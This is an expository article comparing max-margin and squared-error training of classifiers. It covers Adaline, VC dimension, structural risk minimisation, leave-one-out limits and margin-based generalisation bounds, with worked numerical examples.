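# Max-margin and squared-error training of neural classifiers: what margin theory says about learning from few labelled examples

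## What do max-margin and squared-error training ask of a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Machine learning builds a classifier from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct class, usually by a person. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, to minimize a measure of error on those examples. This measure is the training objective, or loss.

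In squared-error training, each class has a numerical target, typically +1 or -1, and any difference between the classifier's output and its target adds to the loss. In max-margin training, the output only has to fall on the correct side of the boundary between the classes by a set margin, and an example that meets this condition adds nothing to the loss.

### Overfitting

A classifier's users care about its test error, the share of new examples it gets wrong. Training can only act on the training error, the share of training examples the classifier gets wrong, which can differ from the test error. A classifier overfits when it matches accidental features of its training examples, so that its training error is low but its test error is high. According to *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992), a classifier with many adjustable weights will probably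 fit its training set perfectly but do badly on new examples, while one with too few may not learn the task at all.

An experiment from 1960 shows the effect on a very small scale. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described a machine called Adaline, about the size of a lunch pail, that sorted patterns of on-off switches into two classes. It multiplied each switch's value (+1 or -1) by an adjustable weight, added up the results together with a constant, and gave +1 or -1 according to the sign of the sum. For the experiment they took the letters X, T, C and J on a three-by-three grid and made 100 noisy copies by flipping a tenth of the squares at random. After slow training on all 100 copies, the machine still got 12 wrong. They then set the weights back to zero, trained on ten copies picked at random, and counted errors on the full hundred. Four such runs gave 25,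 19, 20 and 28 errors, roughly double the 12. (Neither figure is a clean test error, because the hundred copies include the ones used in training.)

Their theory predicted that the excess error, relative to the best setting, would equal the number of weights divided by the number of training patterns. With ten weights (nine squares and the constant) and ten patterns, that is 100%, and the four runs averaged 91.5%. Their rule of thumb is therefore to collect several times as many patterns as there are inputs, and about five times as many to keep the excess near 20%.

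T. M. Cover and R. J. Brown showed in 1964 that a unit like Adaline can, on average, fit about twice as many random patterns with random labels as it has weights (Widrow and Lehr, 1990, *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*). This makes the result less surprising, since a unit with ten weights can typically fit about twenty such patterns, and a perfect score on ten is hardly evidence that it has learned anything.

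### Features and the classifier on top of them

Adaline is a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers, with a non-linear function after each, and the outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's features. The final layer is also a linear classifier, but it acts on the features instead of the raw input.

This two-part picture goes back to the early 1960s, when only the output weights of Frank Rosenblatt's networks could adapt, as Cortes and Vapnik (1995) recall in *Support-Vector Networks*. The earlier layers were a fixed transformation, and all the learning happened in the final linear classifier. Backpropagation, which spread in 1986, let every layer adapt. Xiao and Zhu (2015), in *Margin-Based Feed-Forward Neural Network Classifiers*, still divide a network into "feature abstraction" followed by classification.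 Last-layer retraining, the subject of *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), depends on the same division, since it keeps the features and refits only the final layer on held-out examples.

The division is also why the two objectives are comparable. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) explains that changing the loss changes the task but not the architecture, so one can train the same network with either objective.

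### Scores, margins and four losses

A linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a weight vector, b is a constant, and x is either the raw input or the features. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = -1, the sign of the score gives the prediction.

The score margin, y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The geometric margin is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, which for a linear classifier is the score margin divided by the length of the weight vector, y·f(x)/‖w‖. The difference matters because scores have an arbitrary scale. For example, the classifiers f(x) = 2x - 1 and f(x) = 20x - 10 have the same boundary, at x = 0.5. At x = 1 their scores are 1 and 10, but the geometric margin is 0.5 for both.

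Squared error normally appears as (y - f(x))², the squared gap between target and score. Since y is +1 or -1, this equals (1 - y·f(x))², so squared error too is a function of the score margin alone. With m for the score margin, the four losses that matter here are:

- squared error: (1 - m)²
- hinge loss: max(0, 1 - m)
- squared hinge loss: the square of the hinge loss
- logistic loss: log(1 + e^(-m))

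| Score margin m | -1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Hinge | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Squared error and squared hinge are the same function up to a score margin of 1 and differ only above it, on the right of the table. An example with score margin 3 is well on the correct side. Its hinge loss is zero, but its squared error is (1 - 3)² = 4, the same as for a misclassified example with score margin -1.

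The slopes of these curves also matter, because training moves each score in proportion to the slope. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares five losses for the related problem of ranking positive examples above negative ones. The hinge loss has the same slope for every example that falls short of the margin and zero slope beyond it. The slope of the logistic loss shrinks as the score improves but never quite reaches zero. The slope of squared error is proportional to the distance from the target on both sides, so training pulls very confident correct scores back down. Of the five, only the squared hinge loss has a slope that is proportional to the shortfall and becomes zero once the margin is met.

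### Four points on a line

If two negative examples lie at -1 and 0 on a line and two positive examples lie at 1 and 10, any boundary between 0 and 1 classifies all four correctly.

Squared-error training fits the straight line f(x) = wx + b that comes closest to the targets. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data. The average target is 0, because the classes are balanced, and the average position is (-1 + 0 + 1 + 10)/4 = 2.5, so the score crosses zero at 2.5. The slope is 12/77, or about 0.156. Every point left of 2.5 gets a negative score, including the positive example at 1, whose score is -0.23. The classifier therefore gets one of its four training examples wrong, although a boundary between 0 and 1 would classify them all correctly.

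Max-margin training puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here those are at 0 and 1, so the boundary is at 0.5, with f(x) = 2x - 1. The four examples score -3, -1, 1 and 19, so every score margin is at least 1 and the total hinge loss is zero.

The least-squares fit misclassifies an example, but it does minimise squared error, with a total of 2.13. The perfect classifier has a squared error of 4 on the point at -1, 0 on each of the two middle points, and (1 - 19)² = 324 on the point at 10. Its total is 328, about 150 times as large.

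The easy example at 10 causes the misclassification. If that last positive example sits at position a, the least-squares boundary is at a/4. At a = 2 this gives 0.5, the same boundary as max-margin training. Once a passes 4, the positive example at 1 falls on the wrong side, and the boundary moves further past it as a grows. The max-margin boundary stays at 0.5 for any a of 1 or more. This example applies to a final linear layer whose features stay fixed. A network with hidden layers can learn features that level off past x = 1, which a straight line cannot do.

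### Where the margin objective came from

The squared-error rule goes back to the Adaline work. The operator showed the machine one pattern, read off the gap between the desired output and the weighted sum, and changed every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction shrank the gap, until the gap was zero. Repeating this over many patterns approximately minimises the mean squared error. Widrow and Lehr call the procedure the LMS (least mean square) algorithm, and it is also known as the Widrow-Hoff delta rule. Because the gap is measured from the weighted sum before the machine takes its sign, the rule also penalises over-confident correct answers. Widrow and Hoff wanted few wrong answers, and argued that under their assumptions about the errors, a smaller squared gap meant fewer of them.

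Max-margin training in its modern form dates from Boser and colleagues, who built on Vapnik's earlier work on separating planes. They wanted the boundary with the largest geometric margin for its nearest example. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the boundary nor any distance, so one can choose the scale that gives the nearest example a score margin of exactly 1. Its distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, and maximising that distance means minimising ‖w‖ subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example. In the four-point example, w = 2 and the distance is 1/2. The solution depends only on the examples that touch the margin, called support vectors, which here are the points at 0 and 1. On handwritten digits, their linear classifier made fewer test errors than linear classifiers that minimised the mean squared error.

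Boser and colleagues describe max-margin training as minimising the maximum loss and squared-error training as minimising the average loss. They acknowledge that this makes max-margin training very sensitive to a bad example. In their plot of a dataset with an outlier, the squared-error boundary ignores the outlier and the max-margin boundary moves towards it. For example, suppose nine negative examples are at 0, a tenth, perhaps mislabelled, is at 9, and ten positive examples are at 10. The least-squares boundary is at 5.45 and the max-margin boundary is at 9.5, whereas both would be at 5 if the tenth negative example were also at 0. Boser and colleagues considered this sensitivity an advantage, because the troublesome examples stand out in the solution and a person can inspect and delete them. That argument is reasonable for postal digits, but weaker where nobody can tell which labels are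 wrong.

Cortes and Vapnik dealt with the problem in the objective itself, with a soft margin that lets an example fall short of the margin, or even on the wrong side of the boundary, but adds a loss that grows with the shortfall. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, give the form now in common use, which minimises the average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a classifier that separates the data could drive its hinge loss to zero just by scaling up its scores. With λ = 0.1 in the example with the stray negative, the boundary at 9.5 needs w = 2, so the objective is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. A boundary at 5 with w = 0.2 misclassifies the stray example, but its objective is 0.09 + 0.002 = 0.092, less than half as large. A soft margin with a suitable λ can therefore ignore an outlier too.

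### Uncertain labels and more than two classes

Often an input doesn't fully determine its label. Suppose that 80% of the inputs of some kind are labelled +1 and the rest −1. The score with the lowest expected squared error is then 0.6, the average label. For the hinge loss it is 1, and for the logistic loss it is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. All three scores are positive, so they lead to the same, correct prediction. The 80% can be recovered from the squared-error or logistic score, but not from the hinge score, which is ideally 1 for any probability between a half and one. Max-margin training therefore targets only the decision. With two classes and unlimited data, the hinge loss still leads to the classifier with the lowest possible error, as Nowak-Vila and colleagues recall.

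With more than two classes, the network produces one score per class and predicts the class with the largest. Squared error compares each score with a target, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The usual hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 + largest rival score - correct score), and its guarantee now holds only where some class has a probability of at least one half. With three classes at 40%, 30% and 30%, equal scores give an average loss of 1, and raising the score of the likeliest class by t (up to 1) increases that loss by 0.2t. The average loss is therefore lowest when the scores tie, which gives no prediction.

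### The claim about few labels

Xiao and Zhu make the claim examined here, that networks trained to minimise squared error "need lots of labelled samples" and tend to overfit, while training for a margin works with few. They reason by analogy with the perceptron, a simple linear classifier that had the same weakness. Training it for the margin produced the support vector machine, which did not have it, so they expect the final layer of a network to benefit in the same way. The analogy rests on Vapnik's principle of structural risk minimisation, which weighs training error against the capacity of the classifier, and on theorems from around 2000 that bound the test error more tightly as the smallest training margin grows.

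The toy examples partly support the claim but also give a reason to doubt it. With only four labels, one easy example can pull a least-squares boundary past another example that it had classified correctly. But a max-margin boundary depends on the support vectors, which are fewer still, and if one of them is mislabelled, little else constrains the boundary.

Few experimenters have tested the claim on networks by comparing the two objectives directly. The standard loss for neural classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, it is the logistic loss in the table. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives cross-entropy as the standard choice for classification, with mean squared error often used for regression and the hinge loss mainly for support vector machines, though with some use in networks.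 Most experiments therefore compare either a margin loss or squared error with cross-entropy, so any conclusion about margin versus squared error has to rely on that common baseline. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers under the Hard Margin Condition* (2025) adopts squared error as the classification loss, partly because it did about as well as cross-entropy, and perhaps better, in experiments by Hui and Belkin in 2021.

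## Why do few labelled examples lead to overfitting, and what does structural risk minimisation propose?

Xiao and Zhu's analogy relies on structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out in a 1974 book. The method adds a penalty for flexibility to the training error, because a flexible model can have a low training error and still predict new examples poorly.

### Why a low training error can mislead

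A classifier's empirical risk is its error on the training examples, and its true risk is its expected error on new examples from the same source. If the classifier is chosen before any labels are seen, its empirical risk is a fair estimate of its true risk, and the estimate improves with more examples. Training does not meet this condition, because it uses the labelled examples to choose the classifier.

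Suppose the labels of ten examples are coin flips, so that every classifier has a true risk of 50%. A single classifier picked in advance gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. But among 1,000 classifiers that guess independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That classifier has zero training error, but its true risk is still 50%. With 100 examples instead of ten, the chance that any of the 1,000 classifiers gets every label right is below one in 10²⁷. The chance of overfitting therefore depends on both the number of classifiers searched and the number of examples.

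The remedy is a guarantee, called uniform convergence, that covers every classifier in the family at once. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes it as a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" property. If every classifier's training error is within ε of its true risk, this also holds for the classifier that training picks. If that classifier has the lowest training error in the family, its true risk is at most 2ε above the family's lowest true risk.

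*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) shows that minimising training error reliably approaches the best classifier in a family if and only if, given enough examples, no classifier in the family has a training error much lower than its expected error on new examples.

### The VC dimension

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension h measures this flexibility as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

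Take straight lines in the plane, where a line gives +1 to one side and -1 to the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. No set of four points has this property. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Three points in a row also fail, because no line can separate the middle point from the outer two, but the definition only requires that some set of three works, so h = 3.

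Flat boundaries in d dimensions have VC dimension h = d + 1, so Adaline, with nine inputs and a constant, has h = 10. By Cover and Brown's result, Adaline can fit about twenty random patterns. Its VC dimension is about half that because it counts only points that the machine can fit whatever their labels.

For flat boundaries, the VC dimension h equals the number of weights, but not in general. The classifier that outputs the sign of sin(θx) has one adjustable number, θ, and an infinite VC dimension, because a large enough θ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labelling of suitably chosen points. Capacity can also be much smaller than the number of weights, and the margin argument depends on that.

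### Vapnik's bound

For a family with VC dimension h, n training examples and a training error E, the bound as Jimeno Yepes (2022), in *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings*, writes it is:

true risk ≤ E + (ξ/2)(1 + √(1 + 4E/ξ))

where ξ = 4(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) - ln(η/4))/n

It holds with probability at least 1 - η, for all classifiers in the family simultaneously. When there are no training errors, the right-hand side reduces to ξ. Here are its values for h = 10 and η = 0.05, that is, 95% confidence:

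| Training examples n | Bound with no training errors | Bound with 5% training errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.114 |

The bound in the first row is above 1, so it gives no information, because an error rate can't exceed 1. A machine with ten weights can get 100 examples right and the theory still doesn't rule out that it is wrong on every new one. With 1,000 examples the bound is 27%, and with 10,000 it is about 4%. For h = 10 it first drops below 1 at just over 200 examples, or about 20 per unit of VC dimension. Vapnik calls a sample small when n/h is below 20, so his small samples are roughly those for which the bound is 1 or more.

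The requirement is much stricter than Widrow and Hoff's rule of about five patterns per input, partly because Vapnik's bound has to hold for any source of data and for the worst classifier in the family. Widrow and Hoff's formula estimated the average excess error for one kind of machine, under assumptions about the errors. The true risk is usually far below Vapnik's bound, so a bound of 1.77 means only that we can't tell from the training error alone whether the classifier has overfitted.

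Sterkenburg cautions that the 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample, meaning that the bound holds in 95% of samples. We need a further step of reasoning to conclude that a particular trained classifier with no training errors has a 95% chance of a true risk below the bound.

### Structural risk minimisation, step by step

When n/h is large, ξ is small, and minimising the training error alone is reasonable. When n/h is small, the second term dominates, and Vapnik proposes minimising both terms together.

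Structural risk minimisation first arranges the candidate classifiers into nested families of increasing VC dimension, such as polynomial boundaries of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. It then finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each family. A larger family fits the training data at least as well as a smaller one, but its penalty is also larger. Finally, the method computes the bound for each of these classifiers and keeps the one with the smallest bound.

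Suppose that there are 10,000 examples and four families, with the made-up training errors below.

| VC dimension h | Lowest training error | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 25.9% |
| 10 | 8% | 15.5% |
| 50 | 3% | 19.7% |
| 200 | 0% | 45.0% |

Minimising training error would select the last family, which fits the training set perfectly, whereas structural risk minimisation selects the second, which misclassifies 8% of the training examples. With only 1,000 examples and the same training errors, the bounds for the first two families would be 41.0% and 41.4%, so structural risk minimisation would select the smallest family. The procedure selects simpler classifiers when there are fewer labels.

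Comparing several families requires a guarantee that holds for all of them at once. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes this as accepting a looser bound for each family in exchange for a single bound that covers them all. Here, dividing the 5% chance of failure among four families raises each ξ by only about 0.0006.

Sterkenburg argues that the preference for simplicity is a means to an end, not a claim that simple explanations tend to be true. A learner who wants a training error that can be trusted must give up some fit to get it, whether or not the truth is simple.

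The theory also doesn't specify which nested families to use, and a bad choice can put every good classifier in a family with a huge penalty. In an earlier paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik gave three possible sequences of families for neural networks, made by adding hidden units, loosening a limit on the length of the weight vector, or blurring the input less. He reported results on a postal digit set with 9,709 training examples, where a five-layer network trained only to minimise training error had a test error of 5.1%. The same architecture had a test error of 4.1% with a special form of weight penalty and 3.95% with a smoothing transformation.

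### How a margin limits capacity

For flat boundaries in d dimensions, h = d + 1, which gives a useful guarantee only when d is small relative to the number of examples (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025). This makes it a poor starting point for modern problems. A final layer acting on 4,096 features would need tens of thousands of labels before the bound fell below 1.

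Vapnik's way out was to count only boundaries that keep their distance. Suppose all the data lie inside a ball of radius R, and consider boundaries that must leave every point at least a distance Δ away. Their VC dimension satisfies

h ≤ min(R²/Δ², d) + 1

If the margin is wide enough relative to the ball, the first quantity in the minimum is smaller, so the minimum does not depend on the number of dimensions.

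A short calculation gives the ratio R²/Δ² for boundaries through the centre of the ball. Suppose such boundaries can label h points x₁, …, x_h in every possible way while staying at least Δ from each point. Then for each choice of labels y₁, …, y_h there is a direction w of length 1 with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ Δ for every point. Adding these h inequalities gives hΔ ≤ w·(y₁x₁ + … + y_hx_h), which is at most the length of the sum in brackets. If fair coin flips decide the labels, the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, leaving the sum of the ‖x_i‖², which is at most hR². So for at least one labelling the sum in brackets is no longer than R√h. For that labelling hΔ ≤ R√h, so h ≤ R²/Δ², whatever the value of d.

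For a ball of radius 1 and a margin of 0.25, R²/Δ² is 16, so h is at most 17 however many coordinates the points have. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, the bound on test error is 5.7%. But the limit on h grows with the square of 1/Δ, so h can be as large as 401 at a margin of 0.05, and the bound is then 79%.

Vapnik was willing to map data into enormous feature spaces because capacity is still small there if a wide margin separates the classes. For example, a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs is a flat boundary in a space of about a billion dimensions, which has far more weights than anyone has examples. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the same point about support vector machines in general, stating that the gap between training and test error depends on the size of the selected class of functions, not on the dimension of the representation.

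Cortes and Vapnik tried this on 7,300 postal digits of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear classifier on the original 256 dimensions misclassified 12.0% of the test set. A degree-2 polynomial classifier, with about 33,000 features, misclassified 4.7%. The error stayed between 4.2% and 4.4% for degrees 3 to 7, even as the number of features grew to about 10¹⁶. The rule h = d + 1 would have predicted severe overfitting. The experiment shows that the number of dimensions is the wrong measure of capacity here, but it doesn't show that R²/Δ² is exactly the right one.

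Structural risk minimisation needs its families fixed before the data arrive, but the margin is not known until afterwards. Later margin bounds were designed to handle this problem.

### From the principle to hinge loss plus a penalty

With the scaling from the previous section, the margin Δ is 1/‖w‖, so R²/Δ² equals R²‖w‖². For data in a ball of radius 1, the capacity is at most 17 when the weight vector has length 4, and at most 401 when it has length 20. Raising the limit on ‖w‖ in steps therefore gives a nested series of families.

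Ideally, training would find the classifier in each family that makes the fewest training errors. This is computationally intractable in general, so training minimises the average hinge loss instead. A misclassified example has a score margin of zero or less, and so a hinge loss of at least 1, which means the average hinge loss is never below the training error rate.

Minimising the average hinge loss subject to a limit on ‖w‖ is equivalent to minimising the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖² for a suitable λ. (The factor of one half in the earlier formula only rescales λ.) A larger λ corresponds to a tighter limit and a smaller family. Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio (1999), in *A unified framework for Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines*, derive the penalty from nested families in this way. They also note that the available bounds are too loose to choose the best family, so people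 usually choose λ by cross-validation, which compares several values on held-out examples.

The original method allows no training example inside the margin. Cortes and Vapnik describe it as keeping the first term of the bound at zero while minimising the second. A soft margin lets the first term rise a little so that the second can fall further. Vapnik contrasts this with the usual way of building a neural network, where the designer fixes the capacity by choosing an architecture and training then minimises only the training error.

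### The same penalty works with squared error

The step from nested families to a weight penalty does not depend on the hinge loss. Minimising the average squared error plus λ‖w‖² searches the same families, those with a limit on ‖w‖. This method is called ridge regression, or weight decay in the neural network literature, and Vapnik had already given weight decay as an example of structural risk minimisation for any convex loss. Squared error is also at least 1 on every misclassified example, so its average, like that of the hinge loss, is never below the training error.

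In 1991 Vapnik himself took part in an experiment of exactly this kind. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, trained linear classifiers on 600 images of handwritten digits and tested them on another 600. They used squared error with a weight penalty. (Three of the five authors, Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, published the max-margin algorithm the following year.)

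The penalty shrinks the weight along each principal direction of the data separately, multiplying it by s/(s + λ), where s is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. With λ = 0.1, a direction with s = 10 keeps 99% of its weight, while one with s = 0.01 keeps 9%. The penalty therefore removes most of the weight from directions in which the examples hardly vary and so provide little evidence. Guyon and colleagues added up these fractions to get an effective capacity, which in this example is 0.99 + 0.09 = 1.08, instead of 2 without the penalty.

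With a negligible penalty, the linear classifier made 12.7% errors on the test set. With the best penalty it made 6.3%, and its effective capacity was about a third of the number of weights. Blurring the images as well lowered the error to 4.3%. Adding products of pairs of pixels as inputs raised the number of weights to 66,049, more than a hundred for every training example. The test error was then 3.3% with a negligible penalty and 0.8% with the best combination of penalty and blurring, where the effective capacity was only 196.

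These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the test set was also used to help choose the penalty. But Guyon and colleagues found that Vapnik's bound and the test error were lowest at the same penalty, so the bound could have been used to choose it without the test set. They had to rescale the bound to plot it with the errors, which suggests that it is more useful for ranking classifiers than for predicting how many mistakes they will make.

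*Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (2000), the journal version of the 1999 memo, shows that limiting the weights doesn't reduce the ordinary VC dimension for squared error. Evgeniou and colleagues therefore use a refined version that counts a labelling only if the losses on the two sides differ by a set gap γ. When weight length is limited to A, this capacity grows at most in proportion to R²A²/γ² for the hinge loss and (R² + 1)(A² + 1)/γ² for squared error. Both bounds stay finite in any number of dimensions. They conclude that one framework justifies both methods.

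Structural risk minimisation is a reason to limit weight length when labels are few, but it doesn't by itself favour the hinge loss. A comparison between a max-margin classifier with a weight penalty and a squared-error classifier without one mostly measures the effect of the penalty. A fair test of Xiao and Zhu's claim that squared error needs many labels requires a weight penalty on both classifiers.

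The two methods still differ in that the weight length has a geometric meaning, as the inverse of a margin, only for support vector classification, as *Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* notes. In the four-point example from the previous section, the least-squares slope of 0.156 would imply a margin of 6.4, yet that line misclassifies one of the points. Limiting the classifier's capacity with a weight penalty can't correct this error when the constant b is unpenalised, as is usual, because raising λ flattens the line but leaves the boundary at 2.5.

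## How much does a large margin guarantee when labels are few?

The capacity limit from the previous section depends on the distance Δ between the boundary and the data. Δ is known only after training, so turning the limit into a guarantee for a trained classifier requires a further argument. The results below concern linear classifiers on fixed features, such as the final layer of a network whose other layers are frozen.

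### A margin measured after training

The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the classical margin bound for the set of linear classifiers whose margin is at least some value ρ. But a classifier has a margin only relative to a particular set of points. A boundary that stays 0.13 away from every training example may still pass through a region where new examples fall. Which boundaries have a margin of at least 0.13 therefore depends on the training set, and the set of all boundaries in d dimensions that have this margin on at least one training set has the full VC dimension of d + 1.

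Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, extended Vapnik's method to families of classifiers chosen in response to the data. They counted classifiers by their scores instead of their labels. Suppose a classifier with a weight vector of length 1 has a score margin of at least γ on all n training examples but a high true risk. On a second, imaginary sample of n examples, it would probably make many errors, each with a margin of zero or less. Any classifier whose scores are within γ/2 of these on all 2n points has a similar gap in margins between the two samples, so one of them can represent the whole group.

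The proof then only has to count groups. Their number depends on how many points a linear classifier can label in every possible way while staying a distance proportional to γ from each. The coin-flip calculation in the previous section limits that to a constant multiple of R²/γ², in any number of dimensions. The count covers all flat boundaries, so it doesn't depend on which of them have a large margin on a particular training set.

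If the margin γ isn't known in advance, one can divide the possible margins into slices (1 to 1/2, 1/2 to 1/4, and so on), prove the bound for each slice, and split the allowed chance of failure among them. With 10,000 examples, seven slices cover every margin from 0.01 to 1. Splitting a 5% chance of failure seven ways adds ln 7, or about 1.9, to a term that the bound divides by 10,000, so the effect on the bound is negligible.

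The same question applies to the radius R, because we only see the largest training input. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026) show in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* that, with n training examples, the chance that more than a fraction t of new inputs lie outside that radius is at most (1 - t)ⁿ. With 100 examples, the chance that more than 3% of new inputs lie outside is below 5%.

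In *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002) later extended VC theory to data-dependent families of classifiers in general. They treat classifier design as two steps, first choosing a family based on the data and then searching it for the classifier with the lowest training error.

### Leaving out one example

An older guarantee for max-margin training needs no families. It uses the leave-one-out error, which is the share of n examples that are misclassified when each is tested with a classifier trained on the other n - 1. Because each test example is excluded from training, this error, averaged over training sets, equals the average true risk of a classifier trained on n - 1 examples.

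We can bound the leave-one-out error of a max-margin classifier without retraining. If the omitted example x is not a support vector, leaving it out does not change the classifier, which still gets x right. Such an example has a score margin above 1, and the trained weight vector w satisfies the constraints from all the other examples. Suppose a shorter vector w′ also satisfied those constraints. Then a mixture of w and a small enough share of w′ would satisfy them too, be shorter than w, and keep the score margin of x above 1. But training chose w as the shortest vector that satisfies every constraint, including the one from x, so no such w′ exists.

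Only support vectors can be leave-one-out errors, which gives

average true risk ≤ (average number of support vectors) / n

The four-point example has two support vectors, so the limit is 50%, and retraining shows that the classifier reaches it. Without the positive example at 1, the boundary moves to 5, which puts that example on the wrong side. Without the negative example at 0, the boundary moves to 0, so the omitted example lies exactly on it, which counts as an error.

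The margin gives a second limit, for boundaries through the origin. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give a short proof of it. The max-margin weight vector is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient βᵢ. This coefficient is zero for any example that is not a support vector, and the coefficients add up to ‖w‖², which is 1/γ². Raginsky and Recht show that the hinge loss on example i, when it is left out, is at most R²βᵢ. Adding these up gives at most R²/γ², and since every error has a hinge loss of at least 1,

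leave-one-out error ≤ R²/(γ²n)

They note that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved this in their 1974 book. If some boundary separates the whole population with margin γ, the average true risk has the same limit. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 and a margin of 0.1, the limit with n labels is 100/n, which is 100% with 100 labels, 10% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Jimeno Yepes points out that one can use whichever of the two limits is smaller.

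Both limits describe an average over training sets, so they don't rule out a bad result on a particular one. This matters when labels are few and training sets differ a lot. The support-vector limit can also be useless. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) explains that with many more features than examples, every training example can become a support vector, which makes the limit n/n, or 100%. The paper also proves that max-margin classifiers can still approach the lowest possible error in some such settings, so a limit of 100% doesn't show that the classifier is bad.

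### Bounds for every classifier with a given margin

Another line of work looks for guarantees that hold for, say, 95% of training sets and for every linear classifier at once. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 that a classifier whose training examples all have a geometric margin of at least γ satisfies

true risk ≤ c · (ln²n/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)

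with probability at least 1 - δ, where c is a constant and e is about 2.718. (For a ball of radius R, replace γ with γ/R.) If some examples fall short of the margin, their share is added to the bound, and the rest goes under a square root. This is a large loss, since the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

Large constants also weakened earlier bounds of this type. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) gives them as about 1,000 where they had been stated, compared with 9 or 18 in its own.

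Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, measured capacity in a way that removes the logarithms from the square-root version. Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, the best classifier in a family can match random coin-flip labels on the training inputs. For weight vectors of length 1, it is the average length of the sum of the randomly signed inputs, divided by n. The coin-flip calculation gives an average length of at most R√n, so the complexity is at most R/√n. Measuring scores in units of the margin divides this bound by γ.

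*Mathematics of Data Science* shows that if all training examples meet the margin γ, the true risk is at most 2R/(γ√n) plus a smaller term for the confidence level. With γ = 0.1 and R = 1, the main term is 20/√n, which falls below 1 only with more than 400 examples.

This bound shrinks as 1/√n, while the 1999 bound, which applies when every example meets the margin, shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. In 2003 David McAllester covered both cases with one formula, but an extra term made it weaker than the 1999 bound when every example meets the margin. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen removed that term in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) and reduced the ln²n in the 1999 bound to ln n.

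They also proved that, for a wide range of margins γ, there is a data distribution on which, with constant probability, some classifier separates all n training examples with margin at least γ but has a true risk of at least a constant times ln(γ²n)/(γ²n). Any bound that covers all classifiers with a given margin must therefore include the logarithm.

### The 2025 theorem

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the remaining gap with an upper bound that matches this limit, up to a constant, for every share of examples that fall short of the margin. A halfspace is the region on one side of a flat boundary. Their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 - δ,

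true risk ≤ E_γ + c · [ √( E_γ · ( ln(e/E_γ)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ]

The symbols are:

- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, with inputs in a ball of radius 1.
- γ is any margin between 1/√n and 1. The theorem holds for all of them at once, so one can choose γ after training.
- E_γ is the share of training examples whose geometric margin is γ or less, including any that the classifier gets wrong.
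- δ is the allowed chance that the sample is unrepresentative and the bound fails.
- c is a constant that is the same for all data and all classifiers. The theorem doesn't give its value.

The theorem covers every weight vector of length 1, with no constant b, which an extra feature can replace. If every training example lies more than γ from the boundary, E_γ is zero, which leaves c times ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n. The first term is usually much larger.

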